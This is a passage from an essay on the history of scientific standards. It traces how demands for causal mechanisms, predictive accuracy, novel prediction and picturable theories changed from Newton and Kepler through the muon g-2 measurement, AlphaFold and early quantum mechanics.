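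Newton still believed that gravity had a cause. In 1693 he wrote to the theologian Richard Bentley that some agent must produce it, though he left his readers to decide whether that agent was material. He added that no competent thinker could believe that one body acts on another through empty space with nothing to convey the force. Historians disagree about this letter, because he may have meant only that matter has no such power of its own. His ally Samuel Clarke told Leibniz that attraction without any intervening means would be a contradiction, but that the means might be invisible and non-mechanical. Newton also told Leibniz that he would not object to explaining gravity by a fine matter, as long as it did not disturb the planets and comets.

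In an unpublished reply to Leibniz's letter of 1712, Newton answered the charge that gravity was an occult quality by arguing that nobody had explained mechanically why bodies are hard or take up space, yet nobody called these qualities miracles. He had a point, since every mechanical explanation takes some properties of bodies for granted. Leibniz could answer that size and shape are intelligible in themselves, whereas a power to attract distant bodies is not. By then they were arguing about where an explanation may stop, which better measurements of the planets could not directly settle.

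### How readers came to accept an unexplained force

In the first edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the philosopher John Locke wrote that bodies act on one another only by impulse, or pushing. He later told Bishop Edward Stillingfleet that Newton's book had convinced him otherwise and promised to correct the passage. Locke still could not conceive how gravity works. But he stopped treating what he could conceive as a limit on what bodies can do, because he decided that God may have given matter powers that Locke could not understand.

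French readers took longer to accept Newton's theory of gravity. In 1728 Bernard de Fontenelle, secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, contrasted Newton's method with Descartes's in his obituary of Newton. Descartes started from what he clearly understood and looked for the causes of what he saw, while Newton started from what he saw and accepted the cause whether it was clear or obscure. The mathematician Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis went further and argued that pushing is no more intelligible than attraction. Pushing is familiar because people see it every day, but seeing it does not explain how motion passes from one body to another. If Maupertuis was right, Huygens's own explanations, which relied on pushing, did not have the intelligibility he demanded.

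Successful tests then made the argument about intelligibility seem less urgent. In 1736 Maupertuis led an expedition to Lapland, whose measurements confirmed Newton's claim that the Earth is flattened at the poles. The last serious doubt concerned the Moon, whose orbit seemed to turn faster than the theory predicted. In the 1740s the mathematician Leonhard Euler thought this proved that the inverse-square law was inexact. Clairaut agreed for a while and suggested an additional force, possibly caused by vortices. When Clairaut found in 1749 that a fuller calculation removed the discrepancy, Euler declared the law firmly established, although nobody had found a mechanism for it. In a passage Nauenberg quotes, Euler wrote that if later calculations disagreed with the observations, people should doubt the calculations before the theory.

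Kuhn wrote that Newton's success banished from science the question of what causes attraction, until Einstein answered it with general relativity. By accepting the law on these terms, physicists also lost an explanation of why the planets all go around the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Vortices had explained this, since a whirlpool would carry them all around the same way. Newton's law allows orbits in any direction, and Newton attributed the actual arrangement to God.

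Some philosophers then treated the question Newton had left open as a limit on what physics can achieve. George Berkeley held that only minds are true causes and that physicists can only describe regularities. David Hume praised Newton for returning nature's "ultimate secrets" to the obscurity in which they would always remain. Immanuel Kant saw no reason why bodies should not act at a distance, and so no need to look for anything between them. These views did not come entirely from the *Principia*. McMullin notes that Hume derived his account of causes from his own theory of knowledge.

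The demand for a mechanism therefore weakened in several ways. Newton still aimed to find the cause of gravity but followed a rule against guessing at it. Maupertuis disputed what "intelligible" means. Berkeley came closest to giving physics a new aim, because he thought physicists should stop looking for the kind of causes Huygens wanted.

### Fluids that nobody could see

The *Principia* also made Newton an authority on method. Laudan, in *Thomas Reid and the Newtonian Turn of British Methodological Thought*, writes that the *Principia* seemed to set a new standard of certainty almost immediately. Newton had said that investigators should deduce propositions from phenomena and generalize them by induction, extending what they find in observed cases to all cases of the same kind. He rejected the method of hypotheses, in which people accept claims about unobserved causes because they account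 well for observations. Laudan (1981), in *Science and hypothesis*, found few defenders of that method between 1700 and 1850.

But eighteenth-century investigators also proposed many ethers and subtle fluids, forms of matter too fine to see. Benjamin Franklin explained electricity with one, and others used them to explain heat, magnetism and light. Newton's kind of induction could not show that such fluids existed. Someone who has watched many stones fall can infer that all stones fall, but nobody could observe particles of electric fluid to generalise from. On Laudan's view, supporters of these theories had to give up the fluids or change their method. His second test of an aim is meant to expose this kind of conflict.

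The English physician David Hartley defended the method. In *Observations on Man* (1749) he proposed that an ether fills the nerves and that its vibrations produce sensations and ideas. He admitted that there might be no direct evidence for the ether, but argued that if it explained a great variety of facts, that would be indirect evidence for it. He compared this to deciphering, where people accept a key because it makes sense of the whole message.

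Georges-Louis Le Sage, a physicist in Geneva, worked out the mechanism for gravity that Feynman later described to his students, in which fast particles push bodies together. This was the kind of cause Huygens had asked for, but Euler told Le Sage he would rather admit his ignorance of the cause of gravity than accept such strange particles. Le Sage wrote an essay defending the method of hypotheses, which his fellow Genevan Pierre Prevost published in 1804, after Le Sage's death. In his chapter *The Sources of Modern Methodology* (1981), Laudan uses both men to argue that the change of method was brought about more by scientists trying to save a theory than by philosophers with a theory of knowledge.

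The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who had lectured on the *Principia*, took the other side. Newton's first rule of reasoning is to admit only causes that are true and sufficient to explain the appearances. Reid took "true" to require proof that the cause exists, apart from its usefulness as an explanation. Hartley's vibrations failed this condition. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid wrote that our guesses about God's works are as unlikely to be right as a child's guesses about the works of an adult.

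These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Callergard (1999) argues in *The hypothesis of ether and Reid's interpretation of Newton's first rule* that Reid did not object to unobservable things as such, and that his objections to ethers were scientific. McMullin reads Reid's ban on hypotheses as absolute, but adds that Hartley's theory would also have failed the tests that Boyle and Huygens set for a good hypothesis. If so, someone who fully accepted the method of hypotheses could also have rejected Hartley's theory. Euler can't have objected to all invisible matter, since he explained light by waves in an ether.

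Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, objects more broadly that Laudan relied mainly on what people wrote about method, though they may have been repeating the accepted ideology of science while doing something else in their research. Maupertuis, the naturalist Buffon and the chemist Scheele all speculated boldly in the supposedly cautious eighteenth century. Hartley and Le Sage were also unusually interested in philosophy, so they may not be typical of those who supported subtle fluids. Laudan's examples show that some people felt a conflict between theory and method, but not how many did.

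### Waves of light

The most successful of these theories explained light as waves in an ether. When the English physician Thomas Young revived the idea around 1801, the lawyer Henry Brougham attacked it in the *Edinburgh Review* as an idle hypothesis. In the following decades the French engineer Augustin Fresnel gave the theory a mathematical form that accounted for many optical effects, including some nobody had looked for. Physicists could then hardly reject all claims about unseen causes without rejecting their best theory of light. *The epistemology of light* (Laudan 1981) connects these debates about the ether with the revision of scientific method in the nineteenth century.

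The two best-known revisers were the astronomer John Herschel, who published his *Preliminary Discourse* in 1830, and the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell, whose main book on method appeared in 1840. Both supported the wave theory. They were also among the first to stress that people can judge a theory without knowing how anyone arrived at it. Scientists could then accept a theory about the ether because of its consequences, even though nobody had derived it from phenomena. Whewell was especially impressed when a hypothesis devised for one class of facts turned out to explain a quite different class. He called this a "consilience of inductions". He also valued hypotheses that correctly predicted new facts.

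People were slower to give up the ideal of certainty. Lugg points out that Herschel and Whewell both still believed that some forms of inquiry were infallible, and that nobody tried systematically to base induction on probability until the 1870s. Defenders of hypotheses at first considered their results no less secure than those of induction. So the return of ethers can't by itself explain why scientists came to see all their theories as open to correction.

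### A key that fits

According to Fatollahi, historians have often misdescribed the method that Newton rejected. They have equated it with hypothetico-deduction, in which a hypothesis gains support almost entirely from observations that confirm its consequences. Fatollahi argues that none of the people usually credited with this method held it. Boyle accepted a hypothesis if it was good enough and the best available. Descartes, Leibniz and Huygens mostly required it to be the only plausible one. In both methods, whether a hypothesis is accepted depends on how good its rivals are.

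All four compared this kind of reasoning to reading a coded letter. Suppose the message begins DIFFS, and the reader suspects that the writer shifted every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. Moving each letter back one place gives CHEER, but moving each forward six gives JOLLY. By simple hypothetico-deduction, both keys now have support. A reader who accepts a key only when it is the only plausible one accepts neither yet. The next letters are VQ, which the first key turns into UP and the second into BW. If a wrong key has one chance in ten of turning any group of letters into a word, it has one chance in a million of doing so six times in a row.

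The argument works only if the keys are simple. A reader who may shift every letter by a different amount can turn DIFFS VQ into any message of the same length, so finding a key that fits proves nothing. This is why these writers valued simplicity along with agreement with the facts. They also valued prediction, because letters that the reader did not use to find the key are a harder test of it. Boyle listed the ability to predict future phenomena among the marks of an excellent hypothesis. Leibniz wrote that hypotheses that yield new predictions deserve the highest praise after truth, and Huygens said much the same in his *Treatise on Light*.

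The comparison also suggests where Huygens went wrong about gravity. The reader of the message considered only keys that shift every letter by the same amount. If the writer used another system, the fact that only one of these keys is plausible does not count in its favor. Huygens likewise considered only mechanical causes, and once the law of gravity had succeeded without one, that restriction was open to doubt.

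Newton refused to accept a hypothesis even if it was the only plausible one. Fatollahi's best evidence is a 1690s draft for the *Opticks*, in which Newton proposed that small particles attract and repel one another over short distances. He listed many phenomena that followed easily from this and seemed impossible to explain otherwise, including chemical solutions, the elasticity of air and the refraction of light. He called the hypothesis very probable but would not assert that it was true, because he could not prove it. Later he published the idea only as a question for further research.

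This makes it hard to claim that nineteenth-century writers invented the standard by which they accepted the ether. Boyle and Huygens had already accepted claims about unseen causes and given credit for simplicity and successful prediction. If anyone in this history introduced an unusual standard, it was Newton. Fatollahi's evidence is less damaging to Laudan's own account, since Laudan also held that the method of hypotheses flourished in the seventeenth century, declined in the eighteenth and then recovered. It mainly corrects his description of the method that recovered.

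"Revival" is therefore a better word than "invention", but scientists probably also changed how much weight they gave to each standard. Herschel and Whewell could not require a contact mechanism of every theory, because they accepted Newton's theory of gravity, which had none. Prediction may also have come to matter more. Descartes claimed practical certainty for his particles largely because so many known facts fitted together, and Whewell might have wanted more predictions of new facts. Fatollahi doesn't compare the two centuries, so the case for a change in weighting depends on how later scientists treated theories that explained a great deal and predicted nothing new.

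### Theory first or standard first?

Newton disliked hypotheses long before he had a theory of gravity. In 1672 he insisted that his theory of colours followed strictly from experiments and was not a hypothesis. But accepting a force whose cause nobody knows is different from refusing to guess, and McMullin thinks that Newton discovered how to accept such a force only while writing the *Principia*, when he worked out a concept of force that did not require him to name a cause. The first edition contained few remarks on method, and he added many of the best-known ones for the 1713 edition, after his critics had complained. So he probably wanted certainty before he had the theory, and learned from the theory that he could have it without a mechanism.

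Newton's theory persuaded readers who had not started out wanting a physics without mechanisms. Locke changed his view of what bodies can do because of Newton's book, and Euler stopped doubting the law of gravitation because of Clairaut's calculation.

The order was similar for the subtle fluids. Hartley published his theory and his defence of hypotheses in the same book, but the defence makes sense only as support for the theory. Young and Fresnel had presented the wave theory of light before Herschel and Whewell wrote about method. Yet the standard these later writers needed already existed. Hartley compared his ether to the key of a cipher, a comparison Descartes had made a century earlier, though Hartley may not have known it. And in 1690, in the preface to a book arguing that light consists of waves in an ether, Huygens had made the case for judging hypotheses by their explanations and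 predictions.

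## Numerical precision and successful prediction as new values

Herschel and Whewell wanted theories that predict well, which can mean several things. A theory has numerical agreement if its figures match the measured ones. Kepler's ellipse, for example, matched positions of Mars that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded years earlier. Measurements are precise if they fix a quantity within narrow limits. Tycho's catalogue of 1,004 stars was precise but tested no theory. A novel prediction is a correct consequence that the theory's author didn't know, or didn't use, when building the theory. Such a prediction can be quite imprecise. Physicists could check the most famous one from Fresnel's theory of light just by seeing whether the middle of a shadow was bright.

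### Kepler and the 8 minutes

Tycho had no telescope, but he built large, stable instruments and followed the planets throughout their courses, whereas earlier astronomers had waited for favourable moments. Estimates of his errors vary. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) puts many of his star positions within about 1 minute of arc, which is a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the full Moon's width. That is about 20 times better than his predecessors' positions. According to *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014), he claimed an accuracy of 1 minute but usually achieved about 2. Kuhn, in *The Copernican Revolution*, gives an accuracy of 4 minutes for the planets, still more than twice as good as that of the best observers of antiquity.

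Kepler joined Tycho in 1600 and took on the orbit of Mars. He put Mars on a circle with the Sun off-centre and made it move at a steady rate as seen from another point, the equant. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) reports that he needed at least seventy trials to find a model that gave Mars's direction from the Sun to within 2 minutes of arc. But the model put Mars at the wrong distances. To correct them, he moved the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the Sun and the equant, which made the directions wrong by as much as 8 minutes.

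Later mathematics shows where the 8 minutes came from. Let e be the distance from the Sun to the centre of the orbit, as a fraction of the orbit's radius, and let M be the time since Mars was closest to the Sun, written as an angle that grows from 0° to 360° in one orbit. The corrected circle then differs from the true ellipse by roughly:

misfit = (e² / 4) × sin 2M

With Kepler's value for Mars, e = 0.0926, the largest misfit is 0.0021 radians, or 7.4 minutes. For Jupiter it would have been about 2 minutes, too small to show up clearly in Tycho's data. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* notes that nobody before Tycho could observe differences that depend on e². Kepler was also lucky that Tycho's measurements were no more precise. As *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) points out, they were too coarse to show how the other planets disturb Mars, which would have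 led Kepler astray.

### Why 8 minutes had become too much

In his book on Mars, *Astronomia nova* (1609), Kepler wrote that Ptolemy had not claimed to observe more accurately than 10 minutes of arc. An error of 8 minutes could therefore have come from Ptolemy's observations, but hardly from Tycho's. According to Kuhn, most of the systems Kepler discarded would have satisfied every earlier mathematical astronomer.

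Kepler and Ptolemy could thus have followed the same rule of rejecting a theory when its predictions are off by more than the measurement error. A circular orbit passes this test if the measurement error is 10 arcminutes but fails if it is 4. On this reading, Tycho's instruments made the standard stricter without requiring a change in anyone's values.

But astronomers had been tolerating errors much larger than 10 minutes of arc. Kepler complained, in a passage reprinted in Wisdom Homeschooling's *Brahe and Kepler*, that the standard tables put Mars nearly five degrees from its true place in the summer of 1593. Astronomers with ordinary instruments could have noticed that. They had some excuse, since Kuhn says that no theory could have fitted the error-ridden data Copernicus inherited. Still, Kepler seems to have cared more than they did about reducing such errors.

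Kepler also wanted more than agreement with observations. His first model was accurate to 2 minutes of arc, but he rejected it because no planet could really move that way. Earlier astronomers had accepted separate devices for a planet's motion along the zodiac and its motion above and below it, whereas Kepler wanted one orbit and a physical cause for it. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* (Boccaletti, 2001) describes Greek astronomers as having given up the search for causes in order to describe the motions. So in Kepler's case, an aim new to mathematical astronomy did come before the discovery.

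Numerical fit was only part of why Kepler chose the ellipse. He tried a "puffy-cheeked" curve that fits Tycho's observations equally well, and rejected it only because of a calculation error. He settled on the ellipse once he could derive it from a magnetic force in the Sun, an idea that later physicists dropped. He had been less strict about precision in 1596, when he explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. Most of the figures agreed within 5 per cent. Jupiter's was 9 per cent off, and Kepler wrote that nobody would be surprised by this, given how far away the planet is.

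Kepler's strictness made astronomy more accurate. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography estimates the improvement at nearly 100 times, so later astronomers could reasonably demand a level of accuracy that no theory before his had offered.

### From the planets to the laboratory

Kuhn thought that accuracy came closer than his other four values to deciding between theories. In the same essay he traced how its meaning changed. Before the seventeenth century, only astronomers expected numerical agreement. Students of mechanics then adopted the standard, followed by researchers in chemistry, heat and electricity in the decades around 1800 and many biologists in the twentieth century.

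Newcomers to numerical precision started out with loose standards. In 1785 the French engineer Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published three readings to show that the repulsion between electric charges weakens with the square of the distance. With the charged balls 36, 18 and 8.5 degrees apart on his instrument, he measured forces of 36, 144 and 575.5. The law requires about 646 for the last reading, but Coulomb accepted his result, which was 11 per cent lower.

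Newton's theory of sound had an even larger error. It predicts a speed of about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, but the true speed is about 331. Newton made up the difference with guesses about vapours in the air and the size of its particles. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace correctly explained that a sound wave compresses air so quickly that the air warms and becomes stiffer. Including this effect raises the predicted speed by 18 per cent and removes the discrepancy, which could then be used to measure a thermal property of air.

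In chemistry, measurements came to fit the theory only after the theory had been proposed. John Dalton proposed that elements combine atom by atom, so the weights of oxygen that join a fixed weight of copper should be in simple ratios. The black oxide contains twice as much oxygen as the red for the same weight of copper, but Kuhn reports that Joseph Proust, one of the best analysts of the time, had found a ratio of 1.47 to 1. After Dalton, chemists knew what they were looking for, improved their methods, and got 2 to 1. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) quotes Kuhn's comment that there are "self-fulfilling prophesies in the physical as well as in the social sciences".

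Chemists could not get whatever ratio they wanted. Many of them hoped that every atomic weight would be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas began with great confidence in this idea, but his increasingly careful measurements of chlorine kept giving a value near 35.5, so he gave it up. Physicists later discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37.

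### What counts as reasonable agreement

Kuhn took the example of Dalton from his own 1961 paper, *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*. The paper begins with the tables in science textbooks that list a theory's figures beside the measured ones, for example 1.414 beside 1.418. Kuhn thought that readers, who take such a table as proof of the theory, learn from it what scientists in the field accept as agreement, since the numbers never match exactly. He joked that the fifth law of thermodynamics is that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result".

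There is no general rule for how closely a theory's predictions must match measurements. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, gives Kuhn's examples of how the standard varies between fields. Spectroscopists expected the first six or eight digits of a wavelength to match, while theorists working on the brightness of stars often accepted agreement within a factor of ten. These standards also tighten as instruments and calculations improve. Most discrepancies then disappear, and the few that persist can throw a field into crisis.

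Bloor draws a sociological conclusion by comparing reasonable agreement between theory and measurement to money. Just as a metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one, agreement is reasonable because the profession treats it as reasonable. Kuhn wrote that the only possible criterion for reasonable agreement is that the numbers appear in an accepted text.

That overstates it, because Kepler could compare the misfit with the size of Tycho's errors, a criterion he didn't get from a textbook. Astronomers do need judgement to agree on the size of the errors, as Bloor could answer, but their judgement can turn out to be wrong. In 1929 the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge compared three measurements of the speed of light, which Bokulich and Bocchi list. Albert Michelson had 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Jean Mercier had 299,700 and Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey 299,710, each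 give or take 30. At least one of the stated uncertainties was therefore too small. Birge corrected Rosa and Dorsey's data and got 299,790. The value that physicists fixed by definition in 1983 is 299,792.458. Birge's correction moved the result towards what much better methods later found, which would be an odd coincidence if he had only been enforcing a convention.

### A comet, a bright spot and a planet

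Scientists had praised prediction since the seventeenth century, but three successes between 1759 and 1846 gave it much of its public prestige.

Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, concluded that they were one comet and predicted its return around the end of 1758. Clairaut, with Joseph-Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, spent months working out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. In November 1758 he announced a delay of 618 days, which would bring the comet closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. A German farmer and amateur astronomer saw the comet on Christmas night 1758, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

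Clairaut's prediction was off by about 33 days, or 0.1 per cent of the comet's 76-year orbit. His rival Jean d'Alembert objected that the error should be compared with the delay, which was what Clairaut had calculated. By that measure, the error was about 6 per cent. The two excellent mathematicians disagreed over what counts as reasonable agreement, although both knew the date.

Fresnel's bright spot dates from a prize competition on diffraction that the Paris Academy of Sciences judged in 1818 and 1819. Siméon-Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light consists of particles, deduced from Fresnel's wave theory that the centre of a small disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc weren't there. Another judge, François Arago, tested this with a disc 2 millimetres wide and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

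Worrall found that the judges mentioned the spot only briefly in their report and gave more attention to how well Fresnel's formulas fitted measurements of fringes at the edges of shadows, a kind of effect physicists had known for a century and a half. Poisson went on opposing the wave theory, although in the usual version of the story the spot won over the sceptics.

The prediction of Neptune was the greatest triumph of the three. By 1845 Uranus was about 2 minutes of arc from its predicted place, a quarter of the error that had bothered Kepler. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, the first night of the search, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the place. Le Verrier had the orbit badly wrong, putting the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance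 from the Sun instead of 30, but Galle only needed to know the direction in which to look.

### Should prediction count for more?

John Stuart Mill objected in 1843 to Whewell's special praise for predictions of new facts, because he thought such predictions mainly impress the uninformed. His objection is serious because whether data support a theory seems to depend on what the theory implies and what the data are, not on when someone wrote the theory down.

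A numerical example illustrates the case for prediction. Suppose four measurements, taken at equal intervals, give 2.1, 3.9, 6.2 and 7.8. A straight line fitted to them misses each one slightly, while a cubic curve, which has four adjustable constants, passes exactly through all four. The line predicts about 9.9 for the fifth measurement and the cubic 7.5. If the result is 10.1, the cubic has done far worse, because its constants were fitted to the errors in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that prediction deserves extra credit only because it guards against overfitting. When people can check directly whether a theory was tailored to the data, it no longer matters which came first.

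Mercury's orbit is a test of this idea. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532. Le Verrier tried the method that had found Neptune and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades and found nothing. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the exponent to give exactly the missing 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and within about ten years a better theory of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

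In November 1915, Einstein derived the shift from general relativity. For each orbit it is:

shift = 6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

Here G is the constant of gravity, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the average radius and eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Einstein already knew this figure and had used it to check an earlier version of his theory, but the formula contains nothing he could adjust to fit it. Worrall and other followers of Lakatos therefore count it as a novel prediction, although the fact had been known for more than fifty years.

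Einstein also predicted that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. British expeditions to the eclipse of 1919 reported 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, with sizeable uncertainties, and the results made him world-famous. But in a 1989 paper, the historian of physics Stephen Brush found that almost no physicists, in their technical writings, gave the bending of starlight extra weight for having been predicted. Many thought Mercury's orbit was better evidence, because other explanations of it had failed for half a century, whereas nobody had yet had time to look for a rival explanation of the bending.

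Successful predictions may have led chemists to take the periodic table seriously. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three elements that would fill gaps in his table. For one of them he predicted an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5. Clemens Winkler discovered this element, germanium, in 1886 and measured 72.3 and 5.47. When the discoverer of gallium, another of the three, reported a density of 4.7, Mendeleev told him it should be about 5.9, and a purer sample confirmed this. Brush found that British and American chemists took little notice of the table until these elements were discovered.

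The attention Mendeleev's predictions drew doesn't show that they led chemists to accept his periodic table. Eric Scerri and Worrall point out that when the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882, the citation didn't mention his predictions, and he shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had published a similar table without such bold predictions. About half of the elements Mendeleev predicted were never found.

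The historical record thus supports Whewell less than the popular stories do. Scientists pay attention to successful predictions, but when they explain their reasons, they often give as much credit to a known fact that a theory explains without special adjustment. If so, scientists came to put more value on theories that fit the facts without being tailored to them, and prediction is the most convenient way to show that a theory does this.

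### The muon's magnetism

Physicists now apply Kepler's test to the ninth decimal place and beyond. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, acts as a magnet whose strength, g, is slightly more than 2. Physicists compare theory and experiment using a = (g − 2) / 2. In June 2025 a team at Fermilab published its final measurement, which brought the world average for a to 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 0.000000000145.

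| Theoretical value | Result, in hundred-billionths | Measured minus predicted | Gap in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 261.5 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5 | 0.6 |

With the theoretical value from 2020, the gap between prediction and measurement exceeds the five-sigma threshold for a discovery, and for several years physicists hoped it came from unknown particles. The hardest part of the calculation concerns the strong force, which binds quarks together. In 2020 theorists had estimated this part from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, but in 2023 a new experiment of this kind, in Novosibirsk, contradicted the older ones. For the 2025 value, the theorists relied on supercomputer calculations instead, and the gap closed.

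Two facts count against the suspicion that specialists worked on these numbers until they matched, as they had with Proust's copper. The first of the new calculations appeared before Fermilab had announced any result, and the experimenters hid the exact rate of their clock from themselves until they finished each analysis. Still, when the theorists published the 2025 value, nobody could say why the collision experiments disagreed. The measurement agrees with one way of calculating the theory's prediction, but physicists don't yet know what is wrong with the other.

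### Prediction without explanation

For centuries scientists expected, or at least hoped, that numerical success and explanation would come together. Machine learning often achieves numerical success without explanation. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, entered a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, so every entry is a novel prediction. AlphaFold's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best group. Two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

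AlphaFold 2 does not show how a protein folds, and researchers dispute how much physics it has learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that it had learned an approximate version of the energy differences that make some shapes more stable than others. In 2025 Masters and colleagues tested several successors, including AlphaFold 3. They altered proteins on the computer so that a drug-like molecule should no longer attach, but the programs often still placed it in the same spot.

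In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on a version of Kepler's problem. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted later positions very accurately. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, but the formula that best summarised its answers was nothing like Newton's and changed from one batch of solar systems to another. This result comes from one fairly small network. In 2022, Lemos and colleagues built some of Newton's assumptions about forces into a network, and their method recovered the inverse-square law from thirty years of real planetary positions.

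The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that people who admire such systems have adopted a new aim. At a conference at MIT in 2011, he criticised a notion of success that he called "novel in the history of science", in which researchers try to match a mass of unanalysed data without trying to understand it. His argument has some merit. A field that gives its highest honours for prediction may attract people who want predictions and stop training those who want explanations. The field's aims could then change without any individual changing their mind.

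Others regard machine learning as a new tool for the old aims. Biologists use AlphaFold's structures to interpret blurred images of large molecules and to decide which experiments to run, and many of them still study how proteins fold. The critical tests also support this view. Masters and Vafa looked for physics inside the models because accurate output didn't satisfy them. It may satisfy people who design drugs or forecast floods, but they have probably always cared more about results than about causes.

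Chomsky's claim that the aim is new is less convincing. On Boccaletti's account, astronomers spent some eighteen centuries describing the planets' motions with combinations of circles without seriously asking what moved the planets. The astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli pointed out in the nineteenth century that a combination of enough circles can imitate almost any repeating motion. In this respect the circles worked a little like a modern network.

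Kepler rejected his first circle for Mars as an account of the real orbit, but he kept calculating with it because it gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes. He combined those directions with Tycho's observations to calculate Mars's distance from the Sun at different points, and found from these distances that the orbit was not a circle.

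## Quantum theory and the demand for determinism and pictures

Before the 1920s, physicists expected a fundamental theory to be deterministic as well as accurate, so that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix what happens next. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position and could calculate the entire future. Physicists also expected a theory to describe a process people can picture in space and time. German-speaking physicists called this quality *Anschaulichkeit*. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, considers the word untranslatable and describes it as a mixture of visualizability, intuitiveness and intelligibility.

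A theory can be deterministic without being easy to picture, and vice versa. A formula that turns one list of numbers into the next is deterministic but may give people nothing to picture. A particle that steps left or right at random is easy to picture, even though its next step isn't determined.

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom met neither standard completely. An electron circles the nucleus in one of a few permitted orbits and emits light when it jumps to a lower one. The frequency of the light is the difference in energy between the two orbits divided by Planck's constant. The model predicted the colours of light that hydrogen emits very accurately, but Bohr could not say when an electron would jump or what it did on the way. The model also failed for helium, the next simplest atom. By 1924, in Muller's words, atomic physics was a "lamentable hodgepodge".

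### Heisenberg's tables

In June 1925 Werner Heisenberg, a 23-year-old physicist at Göttingen, went to the island of Heligoland to recover from hay fever. While there, according to the Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The Development of Quantum Mechanics 1925–1927*, he worked out how a simple vibrating system would behave under a new kind of mechanics. In the paper he finished in July, he proposed to base the theory only on relations between quantities that are observable in principle. Nobody had observed an electron's orbit, but physicists had measured the frequency and brightness of the light atoms emit. According to the American Institute of Physics, he dropped the orbits and worked backwards from the light.

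Each frequency belongs to a pair of states, the one an atom leaves and the one it reaches. So Heisenberg replaced the electron's position with a table that has an entry for every pair. The frequencies also add up. When hydrogen drops from its third level to its second and then to its first, it emits light at about 457 and 2,466 trillion vibrations per second. A direct drop from the third level to the first gives 2,923 trillion, the sum of the two. To respect this pattern when he multiplied two tables X and Y, Heisenberg had to add up products over all the intermediate states n:

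(XY)(m, l) = sum over n of X(m, n) × Y(n, l)

With this kind of multiplication, the order can matter. Suppose X and Y are 2×2 matrices that each contain a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The 1 is in row 1, column 2 of X and in row 2, column 1 of Y. Then XY has its 1 in the top left corner, and YX has it in the bottom right.

Heisenberg's mentor Max Born recognised the tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew. Born and Pascual Jordan then wrote down the rule that connects the table for position, q, with the table for momentum, p:

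qp − pq = ih / 2π

Here i is the square root of −1, and the quantity on the right-hand side stands for a table with that quantity along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Physicists could derive an atom's energies from this rule, but they could not use the theory, which they called matrix mechanics, to say where an electron is between measurements.

Heisenberg probably had not adopted a new aim. He admitted that the lack of an intuitive geometrical interpretation was a disadvantage, and Physics Today reports that he and Born both lamented the loss. He also did not follow his own rule strictly. The entries in his tables are complex numbers, and the light's brightness reveals their size but not their phase. Wolff (2013), in *Heisenberg’s observability principle*, argues against reading the rule as the positivist doctrine that science should deal only with what people observe. He may simply have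 stopped using orbits because they no longer helped him. He called the atomic world "fundamentally unvisualizable" in his 1933 Nobel lecture, *The Development of Quantum Mechanics*, but by then the theory had succeeded.

### Schrödinger's waves

Erwin Schrödinger, an Austrian physicist in Zurich, kept the older standard. He knew Heisenberg's theory but wrote that its difficult algebra and lack of visualizability had discouraged and even repelled him (quoted in MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*). He started instead from the French physicist Louis de Broglie's proposal that electrons behave like waves.

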